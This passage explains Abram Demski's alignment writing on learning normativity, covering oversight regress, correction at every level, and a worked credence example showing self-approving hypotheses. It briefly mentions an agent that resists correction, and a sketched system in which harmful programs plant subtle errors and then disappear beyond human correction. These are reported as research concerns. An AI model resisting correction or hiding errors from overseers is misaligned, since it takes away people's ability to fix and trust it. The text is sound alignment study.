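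Readers objected that policy-gradient methods can learn to act without any such predictor. These methods credit a reward to every action that came before it, and the mistakes in assigning credit average out over many attempts. In a revised version of the post, Demski accepts much of this but suspects that these methods work only if the system keeps returning to similar situations. He calls this part of his argument conjecture.

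By contrast, *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* defends a two-level design. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, responds to real outcomes. It trains and limits a faster learned process that may be mistaken. The outer process is poor at planning but hard to fool, which is a reason to keep it even when the inner process is much more capable.

### Leaving no level beyond correction

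Demski takes the opposite approach in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021). He starts from the view that nobody can write down a perfect loss function. Letting a system learn its goals moves the problem up a level, since people must then specify how it should learn them, and they can get that wrong too. He proposes that the system should be able to learn at every level and treat no feedback as final.

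People should be able to correct how the system reasons as well as what it does. Demski rejects the obvious way to arrange this, which is to add an overseer that learns which kinds of reasoning are acceptable. He objects that the overseer "would not itself be subject to oversight", and he sees no reason to think its own reasoning would be any less likely to be harmful. He agrees with the regress argument up to this point, but not with its conclusion that the top level must be unlearned. He wants to remove the separate top level instead, so that feedback can reach the whole process.

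His reason is that a fixed rule at the top would preserve any mistake in it. The realistic agent that resists correction shows how this could happen in practice.

People can't give feedback at infinitely many levels, so the proposal depends on lessons carrying over from one level to another. For example, a system taught not to trust an argument merely because it is flattering should also apply that lesson to arguments about how to learn. Critics doubt that people would give good feedback on such abstract matters, where they often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

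One reader of *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges them and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The reader recognized that the component might accidentally remove its own ability to make further good changes, but thought this could be overcome. Demski replied that the recursion is hard to handle. The system's hypotheses would have to evaluate one another and themselves, so the system's confidence in a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusted that hypothesis.

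This circle of mutual checks could fail if one hypothesis rates itself highly. Suppose the system gives two hypotheses equal credence, and each divides one unit of approval between them. The first assigns 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the second, which assigns 0.5 to each. If the system repeatedly sets its credences to the average approval, weighted by its current credences, the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 70%, then to 78%, and settles at about 83%, without any new evidence. If it gave itself the whole unit, its credence would approach 100%.

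Demski sketched a system that collapses the levels by repeatedly selecting programs that select other programs, until the overall mix stops changing. He found two serious faults in it. Harmful programs at the start could plant subtle errors in later ones and then disappear, leaving nothing in the final mix for people to correct. The system also used a fixed rule to translate people's feedback into changes, so nothing it learned about interpreting feedback could improve that rule.
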